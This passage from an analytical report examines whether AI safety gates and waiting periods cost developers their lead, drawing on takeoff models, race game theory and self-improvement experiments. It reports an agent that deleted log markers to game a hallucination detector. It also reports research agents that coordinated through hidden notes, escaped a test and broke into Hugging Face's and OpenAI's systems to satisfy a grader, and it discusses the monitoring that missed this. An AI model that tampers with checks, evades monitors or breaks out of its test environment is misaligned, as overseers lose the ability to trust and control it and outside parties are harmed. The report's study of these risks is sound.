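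Other writers doubt that automating research is enough for runaway growth. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) points to how companies build training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn. One supplier says that an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. If progress depends on a long series of such repairs, better research software may not lead to runaway growth. The futurist Ramez Naam is also skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

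*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from the computing power a company spends on experiments, which rules out explosive growth from software alone. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. If it is right, a non-blocking wait barely slows a developer, because the experiments continue at full scale and progress does not depend on the quality of the AI researcher.

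### Estimates from December 2026

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, a simulation in which human labor, AI labor and computing power for experiments contribute to research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports what the project's modeling implies for the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei recommends and for two steps Anthropic has taken, its 14-day wait and a six-week delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest model of takeoff, the period of rapid progress driven by AI research, to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

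| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
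| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay at different milestones. A wait adds a little delay in every generation, so the total grows as the milestones become more advanced. For the 14-day wait, the total rises from two weeks to four weeks and then to 37 days. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

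Gould and Bostock attribute the modest delays to the fact that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. This also helps to explain why the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days for each day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for the 14-day wait. A long wait slows research, so new models improve more slowly too, and a 60-day-old model is not as far behind as it would be at full speed. The continuous calculation above shows the same pattern.

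The six-week pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. A run that starts six weeks late can use whatever methods the researchers found in those six weeks. Lifland thinks the modeling slightly underestimates this delay.

All these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous. A rule that covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, as Amodei suggests, would probably cause less delay.

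A gate's effect on competition also depends on whether rivals adopt it. Amodei proposes the 60- to 90-day period as a legal requirement for frontier companies, so they would share the estimated delay and none would fall behind another because of it. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait alone. If its rivals do not follow, the wait may not delay dangerous capabilities by four weeks, because a rival may develop them first. The modeled delay is then roughly how far a company in Anthropic's position would fall behind an otherwise identical rival with no gate.

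On that reading, a developer with a 90-day lead could keep a 14-day wait all the way to superintelligence and still be about 50 days ahead. With a 60-day wait, it would still lead when AI research became fully automatic, but would probably lose the lead before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. So even a developer acting alone seems able to keep a short wait and stay ahead, while a wait of two or three months would use up a typical lead of a few months during the most important stretch of the race.

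Some rivals rely on copying the leader and slow down when it does, so the leader loses less ground by waiting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It nevertheless estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms.

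### Compared with a cut in computing power

Waiting periods slow AI development much less than restrictions on computing power would. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies limit capabilities research to 15% of their computing power. In their example, a company that now uses 64% of its computing power for this research would have to cut that share by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

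Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model cover a more drastic, tenfold cut in computing power. A company that makes this cut on reaching a milestone takes about six times as long to reach the next one as a company that keeps its computing power fixed. That is the median, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. With a sixfold slowdown, a company 90 days ahead of a rival that made no cut would lose that lead 108 days after its own cut.

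The slowdown is less than tenfold because research needs more than computing power. Suppose research effort is proportional to computing power raised to the power *c*, so that a tenfold cut reduces effort by a factor of 10^*c*. The company must also make up for its smaller computers with more efficient software. If progress is *N* times slower, the company's software at any given capability is 10/*N* times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. More efficient software is harder to improve, by a factor of (10/*N*)^*h*, where *h* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the two factors gives *N* = 10^*c* × (10/*N*)^*h*, and therefore

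*N* = 10^((*c* + *h*)/(1 + *h*)).

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies a rough value of 0.51 for *c*. If *h* is 1, meaning that doubling software efficiency doubles the effort needed to keep improving it at the same rate, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.7, which is close to the simulated median.

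The formula also accounts for the computing power that a gate uses. If safety tests took a tenth of a developer's research computing, progress would be about 8% slower. The 14-day wait slows progress by about the same amount in the continuous calculation, so a developer that counts only the days of waiting may overlook half the slowdown.

More computing power can also make up for the time lost to a gate. A developer that does research 1.9 times as fast as its rival could spend 47% of its time waiting at a blocking gate and still keep pace. That is almost enough for the earlier example's 14-day check after every 15 days of research.

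Caps and waits also slow research at different times. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) favors combining them, partly because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a wait come later. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of a rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Compared with minimum allocations of computing power to customers and safety work, the rule allows faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, and it has more effect if takeoff is fast. A developer that adopts a wait now therefore loses little speed at first, while each new model is only a slightly better researcher than the last. It loses the most once models improve quickly, when a lag of a few weeks would also do it the most harm.

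## Does a race push every developer to lower its standards?

Whether a developer can lose a few weeks to a gate and still compete depends on what its rivals do in the meantime, and they face the same choice. Researchers have used game theory to study this problem since at least 2013. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In most of their models, competition makes developers less careful, but a large lead, a small number of rivals or a high risk of accidents can keep standards up.

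### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work responds to. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

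A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
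2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
4. The follower therefore overtakes only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The follower keeps its safety low enough that the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

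For example, let Δ be 0.3 and *e* be 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. Two evenly matched teams take no precautions, even if their enmity is very slight.

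In this model, one unit of capability equals the speed a developer gives up for complete safety. A leader can therefore keep a complete gate if its lead is at least *e* (the level of enmity) times the delay the gate causes. A waiting period doesn't provide complete safety, but if it did, a developer with a 90-day lead could keep a 14-day wait at any level of enmity, because Gould and Bostock estimate the total delay at only 37 days. It could keep a 60-day wait, with its 126-day delay, only if *e* were below about 0.71.

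### Rivals, information and enmity

For more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is high, differences in capability matter more than the speed a team gains by cutting corners.

The simplest case is when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

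The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team.

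Surprisingly, information can make teams less careful. Teams that know they are close to a rival cut their precautions to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing about where they stand have less to gain from doing so. But the order of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is low and skill matters little. A leader that can see its lead is then safer than one that has to guess.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace much of the danger of information to the original model's assumption that even a tiny advantage in score guarantees a win. If luck also affects who wins, cutting corners helps a team less, and a race in which everyone's capability is public is often safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

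The teams also lower their standards by different amounts. When each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in human players, who chose unsafe development more often once they had fallen behind.

### How carelessness spreads

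Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice. The Anh Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. In the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams play safe or unsafe in each of *W* rounds. They share the income from each round in proportion to their speed, but if others find out that a team played unsafe, it earns nothing. The first team to finish also wins a large prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds that the chance of a disaster rises with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

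The length of the race changes how much of a team's income comes from the prize. In a short race, the prize is worth more than everything the team earns along the way, so only a high risk of accidents can make carelessness unprofitable. In a long race, the team also has to sell products for many rounds, so its reputation matters more.

Suppose unsafe teams advance 1.5 steps for each step a safe team takes, as in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Against a safe rival, an unsafe team then takes 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get by being safe too. If precautions are free, a one-in-six chance of exposure each round cancels that gain. If precautions cost a tenth of the market's value, the chance has to be one in three to remove the advantage of being unsafe.

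*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* gives players' earnings in a race where unsafe development can cause accidents. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe earn 68 each if they avoid accidents. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 if it avoids an accident, and the safe player earns 5.4. An accident wipes out the earnings of the player who has it, a private loss that the next section examines. Comparing these two strategies gives four ranges of accident risk.

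| Chance that an unsafe player has an accident | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both play unsafe, and both are better off that way |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both play unsafe, although both would gain if both were safe |
| 51.5% to 92% | Either both play safe or both play unsafe |
| Above 92% | Both play safe |

In the third range, the outcome depends on how many players start out playing safe. With a 60% chance of an accident, safe play spreads only if more than about 68% of players already use it. With a 70% chance, 40% is enough. So at the same level of risk, a careful developer can survive among other careful developers but would be eliminated among reckless ones.

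### More rivals and bigger prizes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the same industry among more companies shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a rival's catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving every company more resources always brings the goal closer, but reduces the risk only when there are few enough companies.

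Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strongly such incentives might push AI developers. In this model a developer accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers its cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is now the mathematical constant. The first term is *Nr* rather than *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from a rival.

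With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month. If a rule slowed everyone equally, nobody's odds would change, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. The takeoff takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developers race, and 69 months with a 6% chance under the rule.

These figures illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model shows how large the incentive to race must be to produce that behavior, but not whether developers face an incentive that large.

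In this model, a developer that finishes a few months late keeps most of its chance of winning the prize. If it arrives 37 days after two equal rivals, its chance drops from 33% to about 31%. If it arrives 126 days late, its chance is about 27%. But if it adopted the 69-month pace and its rivals did not, its chance would be about 1%.

The models differ on whether a careful developer's example helps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of *N* developers slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would have without it. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is three times with three developers and eight times with four. A drastic slowdown does lead rivals to slow down. If one of three developers adopts the 69-month pace,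 the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

### When safety gets easier

A race might become safer as methods for making AI safe improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related case, in which computing power gets cheaper and developers can buy more safety and performance. In its model, performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β and safety is *s* = *AX*ₛ^α·*p*^(−θ), where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power used for each. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises.

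Multiplying spending on both safety and performance by a factor *k* multiplies safety by *k*^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if α is greater than θβ. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, this condition requires θ to be below 1.

A developer with much cheaper computing power than its rivals can be both fast and safe, because those rivals can no longer threaten its lead. But a modest advantage, such as a subsidy for the slightly more careful of two developers, can raise the overall risk by leading the other to cut back on safety to keep up.

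Better safety research can also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if every developer kept the same pace. Because the developers speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, while each of two companies can advance its capabilities at any speed from 0 to 1. Danger begins only when the more capable company gets ahead of safety. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The paper summarizes the danger of racing as an effective hazard λ, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth the same to a company as it is under the model's changing rate.

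- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either could do better by racing.
- If λ is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company can gain by slowing down even if its rival never does.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g*, the rate at which safety advances, is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g* is 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

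In the middle range, slowing down is profitable only if the rival slows down too. In one example, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it instead keeps pace with safety until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, it earns 0.3396. This loss of only about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximizing company racing. Mutual restraint also becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide new models for a long time before deploying them.

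### Who gives up the computing power

A developer that wants to put more computing power into safety research can take it from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options for a single developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

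If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers' share, every capability milestone still arrives on its original date. Reducing the customers' share to 35.2% raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety computing early in the takeoff lowers the chance to 51% with the same loss of services, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. If the chance starts at 25%, the plan with more early safety work lowers it to 14%.

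If the computing power comes from capability research instead, each unit moved reduces the danger by 25% more, because safety researchers also gain time. But cutting capability research's share from 50% to 40.7% delays the developer's better models by up to 1.17 months.

Cutting capability research delays the point at which the developer no longer needs it and can give customers more computing power. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all computing power, they lose less for each unit of danger removed when the developer takes computing power from them now. Below 63.5%, they lose less when the developer takes it from capability research. Cutting research is also better for customers if research already takes more than about 64% of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went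 to something other than paying customers. That would favor cutting research, although the figure also includes free users and internal use.

The simpler result, that taking computing power from customers causes no delay, is more useful to a developer worried about being overtaken. Gan's allocation model represents a rival only through a 12-month limit on delay. It also leaves out prices, so it doesn't count the revenue a developer would lose by serving customers less, or the future computing power that revenue could have paid for. A company could therefore keep its technical lead this way and still lose commercially.

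### When a careful developer survives

"Survives" here means that the developer can remain careful without losing its place or having a reason to change course.

| Model | Conditions that favor a careful developer |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its lead is at least *e* times the delay that complete safety causes |
| Han and colleagues' evolutionary race | Accidents or exposure are likely enough, and enough others are careful |
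| Jensen and colleagues | It has much cheaper computing power, or safety does not come at the expense of performance |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It has few competitors and can credibly commit to caution |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Racing is dangerous enough that its rival slows down too, or so dangerous that slowing pays anyway |
| Gan, racing developers | Arriving first improves the chance of the prize only modestly |
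| Gan, computing power | It takes safety computing from customers and can bear the lost business |

### Where the assumptions matter

Several of these results depend on safety slowing development. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, which means that better performance doesn't make safety harder to achieve. Their example is self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are safe.

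Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a broader version of this reply in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies in many industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish them. They accept that competition could still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but they treat this as a collective action problem that companies can solve rather than an unavoidable result of competition.

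Developers probably have a weaker market incentive to keep a gate inside a self-improvement loop than to make a product safe. Customers can notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't easily tell whether its developer let an unchecked model help build it.

Most of the race models also put too much weight on coming first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the second team gets no prize, however close it was. AI companies can sell good products without having the best one, and customers who leave can come back later, so a small delay may do little harm for most of the race. The assumption that only first place matters becomes more realistic near the end if capability grows faster than exponentially, because a lead of a few weeks could then be decisive.

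In the same model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so it may understate the danger of the race. Emery and colleagues find that the danger grows if the losers' precautions matter too, both because weaker teams take fewer precautions and because each team relies on the others to be careful.

The assumption that players know the risk is the hardest to defend. Gan's racing paper uses 75% as its main estimate of the risk and 25% as a lower one, but also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5% to 10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the three developers in the paper's model would put more than half their computing power into capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

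One overconfident rival can be enough to make the leader lower its standards. In the earlier example, the two teams have a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6. If the follower wrongly believes that AI carries no risk, it expects a payoff of 1 from winning and 0.4 from losing, so it will drop every precaution if that lets it win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety from 0.5 to 0.3, as it would against a rival with the maximum enmity. This raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 70%.

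## When does skipping checks slow the careless rival down?

A rival that skips checks gains time only while its upgrades work. When an upgrade is bad, the rival has to find the fault, return to an earlier version and redo work, and it may also face outages, lawsuits or bans. If this happens often enough, the careful developer is faster on average.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a check takes *V* days. Without it, the developer adopts a bad upgrade with probability *q* and loses *R* days as a result. Skipping the check saves *V* days each time but loses an average of *qR* days, so it is faster on average when *qR* is less than *V*. The break-even probability is *V*/*R*.

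*R* includes the time before anyone notices the fault. If a developer takes 60 days to notice, throws away everything it has built on the upgrade and then needs 30 days for repairs, *R* is 90. The table gives the break-even probability for a 14-day check that stops research and for one that delays research by only 2.3 days. The 2.3 days is the earlier estimate for a 14-day wait during which research continues, if the new model would have sped up research by 20%.

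| Cost of a bad upgrade | Skipping a 14-day delay pays if *q* is below | Skipping a 2.3-day delay pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 46.7% | 7.7% |
| 90 days | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| 365 days | 3.8% | 0.6% |

If a bad upgrade causes a 90-day setback, skipping the blocking check slows a developer down when as few as one in six upgrades is bad. For the non-blocking check, one in 39 is enough. Rivals therefore have little to gain from carelessness if the careful developer keeps its research going during its checks.

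The rule assumes that the check catches every bad upgrade. If it catches only half, the thresholds for a 90-day setback double to 31% and 5.1%. The thresholds rise further if the check also rejects good upgrades.

It also assumes that developers care about average speed, but a developer that is behind may reasonably gamble on skipping checks even if this would slow it down on average. Suppose *q* is 20%, *R* is 90 days, and two developers use a blocking 14-day gate that works perfectly. One is 60 days behind with five generations to go, and will lose if nothing changes. If it drops the gate, it will fall back another 20 days on average. But it has a 33% chance of getting through all five generations without a bad upgrade, which would save 70 days and win the race.

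### What a bad upgrade costs

An upgrade whose measured gain was only noise may do almost no harm. If it slows research by 10% and goes unnoticed for 60 days, the developer loses about six days, plus the time it takes to switch back.

Some upgrades are harder to undo than others. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) points out that a developer can delete an agent's stored memory or restore an earlier version of its workflow. Undoing a harmful change to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, may require a saved checkpoint or a new training run.

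A fault takes longer to repair once later generations have inherited it, because the faulty model may have written code or produced training data for its successors. Later upgrades can also damage what earlier ones achieved. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested trading agents that save lessons from experience. The agents learned to trade in one kind of market, then in three others, and were retested on the first. Agents using a method called SkillOpt lost an average of 0.53 points more than an agent that saved nothing. In the worst tenth of cases, the extra loss was 5.2 points, which the average alone would have mostly hidden. Agents using the other methods all lost less than the agent that saved nothing, which suggests that developers can avoid this kind of forgetting.

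### Self-improving agents with and without checks

The best-known experiment on this question is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions while the underlying model stays the same. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. Each new version must show that it can still edit code before it enters an archive. The system then picks versions from the archive to modify, favoring high scorers that have few descendants.

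After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing which version to build on.

| Version that the system modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
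| Any in the archive, favoring high scorers | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always building on the latest version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one poor change made the next improvement harder to find. Carelessness could slow a rival down in the same way. But the strictest rule did not do best either. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a gate that rejected every lower-scoring version would have discarded them. A careful developer can avoid this loss by keeping rejected versions for research only.

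Only 51% of the new versions in the main run could still edit code. A developer that adopted new versions without checking them would have *q* near one half, and an agent that can't edit code can't improve itself. The basic check is therefore worth making almost regardless of how much time or compute it takes.

Longer tests are harder to justify. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that never tests new versions on coding tasks. It writes several modifications of the same agent, inspects their code and combines the parts that fit together. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, its score rose from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants perform, reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long.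 Both beat ELITE by less than two tasks out of 60.

ELITE is good evidence that a developer can gain an advantage by skipping resource-intensive performance tests. But it still checked automatically that each new agent ran and had the required parts, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed those checks.

Another experiment found little benefit from testing. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used a gate of 10 to 14 tasks to decide whether to accept changes to an agent's memory. Two runs of an unchanged agent could differ by about 12 points on so few tasks, and the results for all 18 rejected changes were consistent with no effect. When the researchers recorded the gate's verdicts without enforcing them, the agent did not deteriorate over the period they tested.

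By contrast, *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) found harmful side effects. Its agents proposed rules to correct their own failures, and the gate replayed old cases to check what else each rule changed. Of the 383 rules that failed this test, 211 reduced the failure they targeted but made protected behavior worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have approved all 211. The true number of conflicts may be higher, because each check covered at most two protected cases. Performance also fell as approved rules accumulated, so checking each change alone was not enough.

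An agent can pass a test by tampering with it. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its model from making up tool calls and their results, which they detected using markers in the logs. One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against instructions, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. Another scored 1.67 through genuine improvements, so choosing by score alone would have selected the wrong agent. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

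Most of these experiments changed instructions, tools or memory, where bad changes are common but easy to undo. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of *q* for newly trained frontier models, and *R* is probably much larger for those models. The experiments strongly support quick checks that an upgrade still works, but they don't show that a careless frontier developer would lose more time than a two-week gate takes.

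### Are fast software teams also stable?

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software developers about how quickly their teams release changes and how often those changes cause trouble. It has generally found that fast teams are also stable. These teams tend to release small changes, test them automatically and undo them quickly, which lowers both *V* and *R*. Their success supports making checks fast, but it is little evidence of how teams without checks would perform.

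AI-assisted work fits the pattern less well. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% drop in stability. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, notes that a year later AI adoption was associated with higher output, but still with more instability. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) suggests that teams have adapted for speed but their underlying systems have not yet caught up.

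According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a 2026 DORA report on the financial returns from AI found larger numbers, with incidents per proposed code change up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because if they described the same teams, the teams would be proposing less than half as many changes as before.

The report's financial model uses a much smaller effect: the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6%. A team then needs only about 1% more changes to deliver as many working ones, although it also has more failures to repair. These surveys show correlations, so they don't establish whether AI caused the instability. Still, there is no sign in them that instability has cancelled the gain in speed, and many companies seem able to deliver more despite more frequent failures.

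### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training runs in May and June for research models it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server for software packages, and could reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when heavy agent activity crashed the server on July 4, the people leading the response didn't know that agents had been using it as a message board. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed.

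The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Between July 10 and 12, agents looking for solutions used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems. They then took control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An OpenAI alert flagged the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Most of the agents already had the right answers and were trying to satisfy a grading rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not use.

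The breach probably involved a fault inherited from training. OpenAI found that during one training run behind the main model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and that training had reinforced the habit. The company had tools that could detect this behavior but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

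The breach happened during testing, so a gate that only delays a model's use until testing ends would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a capable model with the wrong aims can do harm during training or internal tests. A useful gate would therefore need to cover those stages too.

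The breach slowed OpenAI down, though it was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI had also found that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously capable at hacking. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

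The direct cost was small for a company of OpenAI's size. By early August it had spent three million hours of chip time on the investigation, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). The damage to its reputation could matter more, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fifteen state attorneys general told it to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama's then issued a subpoena (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). By October, California had also subpoenaed the company, and there were reports of a federal investigation (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

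Whether better monitoring would have been worthwhile depends on how much OpenAI monitored. If it applied the 20% overhead to all its research computing, progress would take about 15% longer by the earlier formula for cuts in computing power. Three months of monitoring would then cause as much delay as a complete two-week halt, so judged by time alone, monitoring everything would be worthwhile only if it prevented such a halt at least once every three months. Monitoring only the ExploitGym runs would have caused far less delay and, by OpenAI's own estimate, would have raised the alarm in time.

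Similar failures do not necessarily slow rivals equally. Forlini reports that Anthropic, investigating its own systems after the breach, found three unrelated cases of its AI behaving in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic nevertheless said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI, whose failure was more visible, did lose time.

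### Harm that comes too late or falls on others

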